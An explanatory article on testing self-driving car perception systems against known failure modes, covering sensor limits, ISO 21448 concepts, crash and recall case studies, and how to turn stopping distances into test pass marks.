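# Testing autonomous-vehicle perception against known failure modes before deployment

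## How a self-driving car perceives the road and how perception fails

A self-driving car steers and brakes according to a description of its surroundings, which it computes many times a second from sensor measurements. The sensors and the software that computes this description make up the perception system. The description typically includes the position, speed and type of each nearby road user, as well as the lanes and the space free of obstacles. Perception goes wrong in recurring ways, which engineers call failure modes. For example, low sun can keep a camera from detecting the vehicle ahead, and a laser scanner can pick up echoes from falling snow. Manufacturers already know many of these failure modes, so they can test for them before releasing a car or a software update, first on recorded data and later on a moving vehicle.

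### From sensor to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With firm braking (7 m/s²), the car needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 26 metres, which the car covers in 1.9 seconds. Everything from the first measurement to the build-up of brake pressure must happen within that time.

A camera measures how much light reaches each pixel. This gives enough detail to tell a person from a post, but it doesn't measure distance. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) distinguishes what a sensor measures from what software has to infer. With a single camera, the software has to infer a pedestrian's distance from cues such as apparent size and texture, and in lighting unlike the training images it may report a wrong distance with high confidence. Darkness, glare, fog and water on the lens all reduce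 the contrast that the software depends on. A camera needs a dynamic range of about 120 decibels, a ratio of a million to one, to record a bright sky and a shadowed road in one frame. A lit LED traffic light can also look dark to a camera, because LEDs switch on and off too fast for the eye to notice and a short exposure can fall entirely in the off phase.

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) usually fires laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance is R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the round-trip time, about 267 nanoseconds for the pedestrian at 40 metres. LiDAR works at night because it supplies its own light, and *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle’s LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* also rates it as more robust than cameras in rain, snow and fog. Rain and fog still weaken the pulse, and their droplets produce unwanted echoes. Surfaces that reflect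 little of the laser light may return too few points to register. The points also spread out with distance. Beams 0.2° apart land 14 centimetres apart at 40 metres and 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, where only one or two columns of points fall on a person.

Radar sends out radio waves and calculates an object's distance from the difference in frequency between the outgoing and returning waves, and its speed towards or away from the car from the Doppler shift. Fog and darkness affect radar far less than they affect a camera, but radar is weak at telling apart objects that lie in nearly the same direction. If it cannot separate objects less than 2° apart, then at a range of 40 metres it may detect a pedestrian and a parked car within 1.4 metres of each other as one object. Waves that bounce off a barrier on the way back can also make radar detect an object where there is none.

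In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds of sensor outdoors from January 2022 to March 2024, using fixed targets up to 250 metres away and weather instruments spread across the site. In several cases, performance worsened as rain rate rose or visibility fell. But wet sensor windows and wet targets also affected performance, and the uncertainties were large enough that the team found it problematic to name a severity at which a sensor becomes untrustworthy. A specification such as "works in rain up to 10 mm/h" assumes a clearer threshold than these measurements show.

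The car's software has to infer objects such as pedestrians from raw sensor measurements. Detection software, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, finds the parts of an image or a cloud of LiDAR points that probably belong to an object. Classification gives the object a type. Tracking links detections across successive frames, so that ten separate positions become one person walking left at 1.4 m/s. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene, for instance by taking the type from the camera and the speed from the radar. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a report for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, describes how this might work in a generic highway system. In that system, the software estimates the probability that each object exists, raises or lowers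 it with new data from each sensor, and marks an area as "unknown" if it cannot classify it as free or occupied. Prediction then estimates where a pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Planning compares possible paths, commonly by scoring them on obstacle avoidance, lane choice and smoothness, and control turns the chosen path into steering and brake commands.

An early error can pass through this chain unnoticed. Iqbal and colleagues describe a constructed case in which the angle between camera and LiDAR has drifted by 1°, which displaces their data by 1.75 metres at a range of 100 metres. Fusion matches the pedestrian in the camera image to the wrong LiDAR points. Although every later module processes the data it receives correctly, tracking reports the pedestrian's position with too small a margin of error, prediction carries the false precision forward, and the planner accepts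 a gap in traffic that is more dangerous than its own limit allows.

Some cars replace these separate modules with an end-to-end model, a single neural network that maps camera images to steering or to a planned path. It need not produce a list of objects, though some designs add one for inspection. A tester can check whether a modular system listed a pedestrian and at what distance, but can score a pure end-to-end model only on its driving. *When and How Severely* (2026) tests driving models that combine vision, language and action by adding noise to the sensor data and measuring the error in the planned trajectory. A single noise limit for all six driving scenarios turned out to be stricter than necessary in four of them. The study also argues that two kinds of noise with the same average error can carry different risks, because one may produce mostly mild deviations and the other mostly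 severe ones.

### Perception errors and their effect on driving

A miss, or false negative, leaves the pedestrian out of the car's description of the road. The car keeps its speed, and only another sensor, a separate safeguard or a driver can prevent the collision.

In a false detection, or false positive, the software reports an object that isn't there. This is also dangerous. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) discusses an example from the standard ISO 21448 in which an automatic emergency brake reacts to a phantom obstacle and the vehicle behind runs into the car. Detection software reports an object when its score passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold to catch more pedestrians usually produces more false detections as well.

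Misclassifying an object is dangerous mainly because it leads the software to predict the object's movement wrongly. If the software labels a pedestrian as a post, it will predict that she stays where she is. A delay has much the same effect as a wrong distance. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres during a half-second delay, so the effect is the same as if the software had placed the pedestrian 7 metres too far away. In either case, a car that would otherwise have stopped just short of her hits her at roughly 35 km/h.

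Flicker occurs when the software detects an object in some frames but misses it in others. After a gap, the tracker may drop a pedestrian and then track her as a new object, with no history from which to estimate her speed reliably. Frame-by-frame scores don't account for when the misses occur. Software that detects her in eight of ten frames scores 80% whether the two misses are far apart or consecutive, just when the planner needs her speed.

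*An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes two causes of such errors. The first is a physical condition that degrades the sensor's measurement. Fog, for example, scatters light and reduces the image's contrast, so the features that mark a person disappear and the software fails to detect the person. The second is an object that is hard to recognise even when the measurement is good, because it blends into its background, is partly hidden, or looks like a different kind of thing. The paper's example is the white trailer against a bright sky that a Tesla's camera system failed to recognise before a crash in 2016. The distinction matters for testing because adding artificial fog to ordinary recordings tests only for the first cause, while recordings of unusual objects in clear weather test only for the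 second.

### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

A car may miss a pedestrian because its camera has failed, because a working camera faces low sun, or because somebody has set out to deceive it. The car industry deals with these causes under separate standards. A table in the 2021 draft of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, assigns failures of electrical and electronic systems to ISO 26262, performance limits and gaps in the specification to ISO 21448, and attacks on security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. The published standard (2022) keeps this division and excludes both the faults that ISO 26262 covers and cybersecurity threats. ISO 26262 covers programming errors as well as hardware faults such as a dead chip.

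These categories are harder to separate in practice. Suppose a detector misses people wearing a jacket with a certain pattern. If someone wears the jacket because he likes it, the case belongs with unusual clothing under ISO 21448. If he wears it to make cars miss him, it looks like an attack, but he hasn't broken into any system, so the draft's phrase about security vulnerabilities does not obviously fit. The test is the same in both cases, but the estimate of how often the situation will arise differs because attackers choose when to cause it.

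Most known failure modes of perception fall under ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and the whole field uses its vocabulary. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system's specification or performance. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the world that activates the weakness and so contributes to hazardous behaviour, even though no part is broken. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise-control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The weakness doesn't show on a straight road, but when a slower vehicle is ahead on a curve, which is the triggering condition, the car brakes too late.

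The trigger is often a combination of factors. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) points out that the triggering condition for a miss includes the missed object itself as well as any other contributing factors, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance. A test described as "a pedestrian in grey clothing at 40 metres in fog" is therefore closer to what the standard means than one described only as "fog".

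Not every suspected trigger turns out to be one. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) explains that the standard uses the term "potential triggering condition" only for a condition whose effect nobody has yet established. Xing and colleagues identified 87 such conditions for one automated vehicle and tested 20 of them in the field, where eight led to risky behaviour.

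### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, based on whether the designers know of the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the designers** | Area 1: the car handles low sun on a route where the team has tested it | Area 2: the team knows that the car misses pedestrians in low sun |
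| **Unknown to the designers** | Area 4: the car copes with a situation nobody thought of | Area 3: the car fails in a situation nobody thought of |

Becker and colleagues, who worked from the 2019 forerunner of the standard, describe how scenarios move between the areas. A scenario moves from unknown to known when a road test, simulation or analysis reveals a new hazard. It becomes known and safe when engineers then change the system, or restrict where it may operate, and show that the change or restriction works.

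Tests of known failure modes apply to that last step, so they shrink only the known hazardous area. A car may pass a thousand glare tests and still fail in a situation that nobody listed. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the standard recommends other methods, which Betschinske and colleagues summarise as exploration of real-world scenarios and long-term fleet testing. The two kinds of work overlap somewhat, because engineers who vary a known scenario in simulation can find a combination they had not foreseen. Still, the industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed thought it unlikely that anyone will ever eliminate the unknown hazardous area. The scenarios that remain in it add to the residual risk, which is the risk left after all safety measures.

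### Automation levels, operating domain and levels of testing

The consequences of a miss depend on whether a human is supervising the car. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale of driving automation, published by SAE International, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the car offers driver assistance and a human must supervise it at all times. From Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task, but at Level 3 a person must still take over on request. Becker and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 15 seconds for that takeover, during which a car at 130 km/h covers 360 to 540 metres. A Level 4 system is driverless within limits, and a Level 5 system would be driverless everywhere. The 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 covered only Levels 1 and 2, but the 2022 standard extends to Level 5.

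A Level 4 system's operating domain (called the operational design domain in the standards) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its makers designed it. The domain determines which failure modes need a test. Snow, for example, is irrelevant to a service that reliably stops when snow falls. Smith and colleagues note that a rainfall limit means little unless the specification also gives the time and area over which the rate applies, since a brief downpour can blind a sensor while the hourly average stays low.

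Testers can check the system against a failure mode at several levels, from a file on a computer to a car on the road. At most levels, they use perturbations, which are controlled changes to sensor data that imitate a difficult condition at different degrees of severity.

| Level of testing | Input | What runs | Does the car's driving change the next input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level test | Recorded data, with or without perturbations | Perception software alone | No |
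| Closed-loop test in simulation | Simulated sensor data | Perception, planning and control software | Yes |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Recorded or simulated data | The computers used in the vehicle | Only with a simulator |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop test | Altered sensor data, fed in during driving | A complete, moving car | Yes |
| Track or road test | The physical scene | A complete, moving car | Yes |

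The last column marks the largest difference in what a test can establish. A recording shows the pedestrian approaching as seen from the camera car's original path, regardless of what the software under test would have done. A model-level test can establish that the software detected her half a second late. It can't establish whether the car would still have stopped, because that depends on the car's speed, planner and brakes, which a recording leaves out.

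## Listing the failure modes to test

Engineers can test a failure mode only if it is described precisely enough that two of them would build the same test from the description. Each entry in the list links a condition in the world to an error in the car's perception of the road, and that error to a dangerous action by the car. Engineers can find entries in crash investigations and recalls, their own fleet's logs, structured hazard analysis, the physics of the sensors, and published attacks on perception systems. Crash records contain failures that have actually happened, but there are few of them and they come only after a crash. Analysis can find a failure before anyone is hurt, though many of the conditions it identifies turn out to be harmless.

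### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car running Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had cameras, radar and LiDAR, and the system reported no sensor fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed how the software had classified her.

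| Seconds before impact | Type assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
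| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking towards the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles to follow the lane they were in. It could predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Under ISO 21448, this is an insufficiency of specification.

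A correct prediction would have helped even 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away. The car would have needed about 42 metres to stop if it had braked as hard as the system allowed, given the system's limit on how quickly braking could build up.

The software's response was also at fault. When it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared false alarms. By then the car could no longer avoid the collision, and in that case the system was designed only to slow the car gradually and alert the operator. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

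The list should therefore include two entries from this crash, one for perception and one for response. In the perception entry, a pedestrian pushes a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The software keeps changing how it classifies her, so it loses her direction of travel and the car doesn't brake. A tester can measure how many times the classification changes, how long the software takes to recover her speed after each change, and when her predicted path first enters the car's lane. Counting detections would miss the failure, because the software was tracking her almost the whole time. The response entry is the delayed and then weak braking. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

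Anyone listing failure modes from an accident report has to read more than the probable cause. The Nation Thailand reported that the NTSB gave the probable cause as the visually distracted human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. A list compiled from such statements would omit lost tracking history.

### Separating a perception failure from a wrong response

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and drove on at reduced speed, according to the defect notice Waymo filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

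The car detected the water but seems to have responded to it wrongly. Perception also failed if the software badly underestimated the depth, for example as 10 centimetres instead of 60. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, and "potentially untraversable" doesn't specify the depth that the software estimated.

Engineers can separate perception failures from response failures by rerunning the event in simulation. They first replace the software's description of the scene with the true one, including the water's real depth. If the car still drives into the water, its response is wrong. They then compare the car's original description with the truth, checking when it first reported water and what extent and depth it reported. An error there is a perception failure, and an event can involve both. Waymo allowed for both in another recall, over freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573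 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributed the problem to wrongly prioritising other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

The flood entry should include both shallow and deep water. FOX 7 Austin reported in *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* that a Waymo blocked traffic in Austin in early May, apparently because of water on the road, while witnesses saw human drivers get through in the next lane. Software that stops at every puddle would pass a test that used only deep water. The entry should vary the depth and length of the flooded stretch, the car's speed, the light, and whether the water is moving, on roads with speed limits of 40 mph and above.

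Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This makes a car less likely to meet deep water but doesn't change how it responds when it does. The entry should therefore stay open until the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing when it filed the report, has passed the test.

### Searching the fleet's logs

Zoox's recall of 105 robotaxis in July 2026 shows how a company can use its own records. On 20 June, an empty Zoox car in Las Vegas encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene nobody had yet marked off with cones. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it out in reverse. Over the next two and a half weeks, Zoox looked for similar events and concluded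 that it had experienced no others. The company released new software on 15 July.

Searching the logs for the label "smoke" would miss the cases where the software failed to recognise it. Engineers have to search for signs that appear whether or not the software recognised the smoke, such as a sudden loss of image contrast, a dense cluster of LiDAR points close to the car, hard braking with no recorded object, or a call for remote help. Zoox doesn't state its search criteria in the filing, so its claim of "the only event" is hard for outsiders to assess.

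Logs can also reveal failures that have not yet caused an incident. For the Tempe failure, a team could search for every object whose classification changed more than twice in three seconds. Most of those cases would have ended harmlessly, and counting them would show how often the error occurs.

### Deriving conditions from an ontology of the scene

An ontology is a formal catalogue of the kinds of things in a domain, with their properties and relations. Xing and colleagues built two ontologies, one of things in the traffic environment that can disturb perception and one of the stages of perception, from the sensor's signal to the recognised object. The first covers objects the car must respond to, such as pedestrians and obstacles; things it should ignore, such as leaves and litter; and conditions that affect the whole scene, such as rain, light and airborne particles.

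The analysis then has three steps:

1. Pair something in the scene with a stage of perception, assume the worst plausible value of each of its properties, and judge the effect. For an obstacle and the reflection of a laser pulse, the worst surface material is one that reflects very little light. It greatly weakens the returning signal and slightly reduces the number of returns.
2. Turn each serious effect into a condition that a tester can picture, such as a carton of poorly reflecting material on the road. Relations between objects add further cases, such as a pedestrian whose legs are hidden behind traffic barrels of the same colour as his clothes.
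3. Grade each condition from 1 to 4 for how probable the worst case is and from 1 to 4 for how critical the resulting perception failure would be.

Engineers can use sensor physics to list some failure modes before an incident reveals them. For example, airborne particles disturb a laser pulse much as rain and fog do, so engineers can predict trouble in dust or smoke.

The team applied the method to its own automated road sweeper, which used a camera to recognise pedestrians and cyclists and two LiDARs to detect kerbs and obstacles. Of the 20 conditions tested, 15 changed the sweeper's behaviour. Of these, eight led to risky behaviour, including two cases where the safety driver prevented a collision (the paper's text calls them collisions). Five others made the sweeper hesitate to brake, and two had no dangerous effect. In one test, fallen leaves partly covered the camera. The sweeper drove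 on as normal, and because its LiDAR registered the pedestrian as a fixed obstacle, it tried to steer around the person instead of stopping.

Fifteen out of 20 is a high yield, but the team had picked conditions it considered typical, so the other 67 may contain fewer real problems. The list also depends on what the analysts include. The ontology covers airborne particles, but for the sweeper the team selected only rain and light from the conditions that affect the whole scene, so the list would have omitted smoke even though the method can handle it. The conditions are also described in words without quantities, so "Water droplets cover the LiDAR" doesn't tell a tester how many droplets to apply.

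### Working backwards from dangerous driving

MoSAFE works backwards from the car's behaviour. Engineers take something the car should do, such as brake for a stopped vehicle, and apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" to find dangerous deviations. They model how large a deviation would cause a crash, then trace it back through the planner, the tracker and the detection software to the sequence of perception errors that would produce it. In STEAM, the causal model behind MoSAFE, the danger comes from sequences of errors, because a car can usually make up for a single missed frame by braking harder afterwards.

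In the method's worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It should stop 5 metres behind the vehicle, and it starts braking at 1 m/s² when it is 112.5 metres from that point. Whenever the software stops detecting the vehicle, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² up to its original speed. It can brake at up to 8 m/s². In this model, interruptions in detection totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a crash, whenever they occur. The worst moment for an interruption of that length is when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is some 8 metres from the vehicle. Interruptions totalling more than 3.57 seconds can lead to an impact above 10 m/s, which is in the highest of four severity classes.

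The approach takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames at ten frames per second. In the model, fewer than 19 missed frames therefore cannot cause a crash, so the entry becomes "19 or more misses in 150 frames while approaching a stopped vehicle", which a tester can count directly. The figure is cautious in that a tracker retains objects through short detection gaps, so some misses never reach the planner. But the model also ignores reaction delays and errors in measured distance, so a real system might crash after fewer misses.

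The next step is to divide the operating domain into groups of conditions, such as wet roads at night, and measure how often the dangerous pattern occurs in each. The expected rate of the pattern is

rate of pattern = P(pattern | conditions) × rate at which the conditions occur

MoSAFE's developers argue that identifying triggering conditions may be neither feasible nor necessary. A detector can miss an object because of its surroundings or some quality of the image that nobody can put into words, and error rates for each group of conditions would still give statistical assurance. This argument holds for conditions that the test recordings contain, but recordings of ordinary driving will hardly ever include a burning building beside an open lane, so somebody has to think of smoke before anyone records or simulates it. The ontology is better for suggesting which conditions to include, and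 the backward analysis shows which errors to count once the data exist.

### A full entry for heavy smoke

The core of the entry below comes from the Zoox filing, and the rest from sensor physics and from asking what else could happen in the same place.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Dense smoke drifts across an open lane at a fire scene without cones; people, hoses or vehicles may be in or behind it |
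| Affected sensors | Cameras lose contrast; LiDAR loses range and receives echoes from the smoke; radar probably suffers least, which a test should confirm |
| Perception error | The software reports the hidden lane as free, reports the smoke too late, or takes it for a solid object |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car enters too fast to stop within the distance it can see, brakes hard in front of following traffic, or blocks the fire crew |
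| Exposure | One known event in Zoox's fleet; rate unknown without the mileage |
| Severity | Highest class if the car can hit a firefighter at road speed; no injuries in the known event |
| Measurable parameters | Density and depth of the smoke, car speed, distance at first detection, position and type of hidden objects, presence of cones |

Testers should specify smoke density numerically. If σ is the fraction of light lost per metre over a very short distance, the fraction remaining after a distance R is e^(−σR). A LiDAR pulse travels out and back, so the fraction remaining is e^(−2σR). With σ = 0.1 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 30 metres, 14% of the light from an object 20 metres away reaches the camera, but less than 2% of the laser light remains after the round trip. Smoke can affect infrared laser light and visible light differently, so testers should measure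 σ for both.

Whether a given density of smoke is dangerous depends on the car's speed. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 9 metres from 30 km/h. If it can see only 15 metres into the smoke, it can stop within that distance from 30 km/h but not from 50 km/h. Zoox described its update as improving an existing ability to detect and respond to smoke, so a useful test would raise the density step by step to find the point at which the car no longer does so reliably.

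The exposure field is the weakest. One observed event gives a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 events for the true average over the same mileage. The team could narrow this range with fire-service records of roadside fires in the operating domain. Reports about other fleets also help. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA told the companies the agency had documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes. Smoke may not have been a factor in all of these cases, so the team can't use that count directly in the smoke entry.

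### Ranking the entries

A common scheme, which ISO 21448 borrows from ISO 26262, grades severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3), meaning how well the people involved could still prevent the harm. For a driverless car, controllability often depends on a pedestrian or another motorist. Xing and colleagues use C for criticality, so teams that combine lists should check what each letter stands for.

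How often a car meets a condition is a poor basis for ranking on its own. Suppose a car meets low sun every 100 kilometres and loses the vehicle ahead for a dangerous length of time in one of 100,000 such encounters. That makes one dangerous error per 10 million kilometres. If it meets dense smoke every 200,000 kilometres but fails one time in ten, it makes one per 2 million kilometres. Smoke therefore ranks higher, although the car meets low sun 2,000 times as often. The likely presence of firefighters on foot raises smoke's rank further.

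Early in a project, nobody knows most of these numbers. A blank should not count as a low score, or the least-studied conditions will stay at the bottom of the list. If an entry has high severity but unknown exposure, a cheap first test on recorded or simulated data is often the quickest way to find out whether it belongs on the list.

### How lists go wrong

Vague wording is the easiest fault to spot. Zoox described the smoke defect as arising "in certain situations", without giving a tester the smoke density, speed or distance. A year earlier, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the company had described a defect far more exactly, in enough detail that an engineer could set up the test with a dummy. The car is stopped, about to set off or moving at less than 0.5 m/s, a person is lying right beside it, and the car may set off without continuing to detect that person.

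Incident reports are also incomplete. In its Zoox investigation, NHTSA counted four collisions with pedestrians or other vulnerable road users, one of which fell outside the agency's standing order on crash reporting. In the flood case, SFist mentions videos of Waymo cars stalled on flooded streets in Austin, which do not appear in the recall report's chronology. A list drawn only from official filings would miss such events, and near misses rarely enter any public record.

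Some lists grow only after crashes, with one entry per crash that covers only what happened in it. The companies concerned already knew about flooding and smoke, since Waymo's car detected the water and Zoox's software had some ability to handle smoke. But they lacked a test at the depth or density where the car's behaviour became dangerous. A team that writes up the Las Vegas event should vary its parameters well beyond what happened that day, and add steam, dust and exhaust plumes, which can hide a lane much as smoke does.

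## Setting the pass mark for each test

For each failure mode on the list, testers need a pass mark, a number that determines whether the perception system performed well enough. They can set it by starting from a possible collision and working back to the perception errors that the car can tolerate. The scores researchers use to rank detection software are a poor choice because they average over thousands of objects, most of which the car would never have hit.

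### What benchmark scores leave out

The most common score is average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall. At a given detection threshold, precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the software reports:

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of misses. Testers vary the threshold and plot precision against recall, and AP is the area under the curve.

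*nuScenes* (2019), the paper behind a widely used dataset of urban driving, counts a detection as correct if its centre lies close enough to the object's true centre on the ground. It calculates AP for ten classes of object at four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres), and the mean of those 40 values is the mean average precision, mAP. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds five average errors, in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing:

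NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

Neither mAP nor NDS accounts for where an object is relative to the car's path. Suppose a test set holds 2,000 cars and 700 pedestrians, roughly the dataset's ratio of vehicles to pedestrians. Missing one distant parked car lowers recall for cars by 0.05 percentage points, and missing one pedestrian in the lane lowers recall for pedestrians by 0.14. Each class makes up a tenth of mAP, so the two misses lower it by about 0.005 and 0.014 points. The missed pedestrian has a larger effect only because the data contain fewer pedestrians, and missing one on the far pavement would have the same effect. Both effects halve in NDS because mAP makes up half of the score, and the five errors that make up the rest cover only objects that the software found.

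Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, deleted five vehicles at a time from the correct list of objects in each scene. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) stayed roughly the same whether the deleted vehicles were near or distant, fast or slow.

An average can also hide poor performance at long range. *Foundation4D* (2026) reports an mAP of 38% for its five main classes, but the figure is 52% within 64 metres and 11% between 108 and 200 metres. mAP also doesn't measure delay. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated car's planner the true list of objects, but late. The driving score fell as the delay grew, while mAP stayed at 100.

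Benchmark scores still give some information about collision risk. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several scores with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. The correlation was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for a version of NDS that also checks whether the reported box covers the whole object as seen from the car and places the object no farther away than it really is. Such a correlation helps a team choose between two detectors, but it doesn't give a score above which the car is safe.

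### From stopping distance to a pass mark

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a pedestrian who is standing in its lane. The car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If v is the speed, t the reaction time, g the time lost to missed detections and a the deceleration, the distance it needs is

D = v(t + g) + v²/2a

With no misses, D is 10 + 33 = 43 metres. One second of missed detections adds 20 metres, raising D to 63 metres. If the pedestrian is only 43 metres away when that second begins, the car hits her at about 15 m/s (56 km/h).

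By this calculation, the software must be able to detect a pedestrian in the lane from 63 metres, and from that point it may lose no more than one second before the car starts to brake. A first detection one second late uses up the whole allowance, as does a one-second gap in detection.

Tyres grip less on a wet road, so the table assumes a braking deceleration of 4 m/s². A team should replace this figure with measurements from its own car.

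| At 20 m/s with a 0.5 s reaction | Dry road, 6 m/s² | Wet road, 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance with no misses | 43 m | 60 m |
| Required detection distance with a one-second gap | 63 m | 80 m |
| Longest tolerable gap if detection starts at 63 m | 1.0 s | 0.17 s |

At ten frames per second, the tolerable gap shrinks from ten frames to one on a wet road. The pass mark therefore has to be stricter in rain, when the sensors are also likely to perform worse. The team can improve detection or make the car slow down. At about 17 m/s (62 km/h) on a wet road, a one-second gap is again tolerable with detection from 63 metres.

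The required distance also shows whether a benchmark is relevant. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the nuScenes benchmark scores pedestrians only up to 40 metres away and vehicles up to 50. Software could earn a perfect score on it without detecting a pedestrian at 43 metres. Gupta, Kanjani and colleagues raised this problem for highway speeds in *Far3Det* (2022). At 130 km/h, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 127 metres on the dry road and 181 on the wet one. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* benchmark scores objects out to 150 metres, which covers only the dry case.

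Testers must also specify whether a gap limit applies to the detector or the tracker. In the example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive detector misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A limit on the detector's output would therefore have to be below 14 consecutive misses. The study uses a much stricter standard, under which a single miss in the region ahead counts as hazardous.

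Published gap figures are hard to use as pass marks. The nuScenes tracking benchmark includes the "longest gap duration", the longest time a tracker loses each object, averaged over all objects. Entries in the 2019 challenge ranged from 1.38 to 5.93 seconds. All exceeded the one-second allowance, but the average includes many objects that were never in the car's way, and a tester needs the longest gap for the pedestrian in the lane.

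The formula assumes one stationary object and a detection gap that ends before braking starts. For gaps during braking, the MoSAFE calculation gives limits such as 19 misses in 150 frames. If a driver is the fallback, the half second must be extended to include the time a warning takes to take effect.

### Simulating the tolerable errors

In heavier traffic, a single formula can't cover every interaction between road users. *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh, Hari and colleagues) proposes using simulation to find the limits on perception error. The method starts with a scenario that the car handles safely when its perception is perfect. At each time step, it adds an error to the car's description of the scene, lets the planner respond, and checks whether the car comes too close to anything. The error sequences that leave the car safe form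 a region, and the boundary of that region, called the "safe contour", becomes the requirement.

The stopping example shows why the boundary matters more than separate limits. Suppose the planner brakes fully once the software reports the pedestrian within 63 metres. A gap of g seconds delays braking by 20g metres, and an overestimate of her distance by e metres delays it by e. The car has 20 metres to spare, so it stops in time only if

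20g + e ≤ 20

A one-second gap in detection and a 10-metre overestimate of distance are each tolerable alone, so each would pass its own test, but together they cause a crash.

The number of combinations becomes enormous when there are many objects and time steps. Singh and colleagues suggest leaving out objects that could not collide with the car, and simulating only movement, without images, so that a ten-second scenario takes milliseconds to run. Software can also search for combinations that cause harm. Singh and colleagues describe the method but do not test it, and they warn that the resulting requirements need checking in the real world.

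A related technique draws the errors from a statistical model of how a real perception system fails. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes how researchers use these models to estimate the failure probability of automatic emergency braking. Some argue that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the model reproduces the main characteristics and probabilities of the errors. This condition is hard to meet. For example, if the model treats misses as independent from frame to frame but glare actually causes long runs of them, the simulation will contain far too few dangerous gaps in detection.

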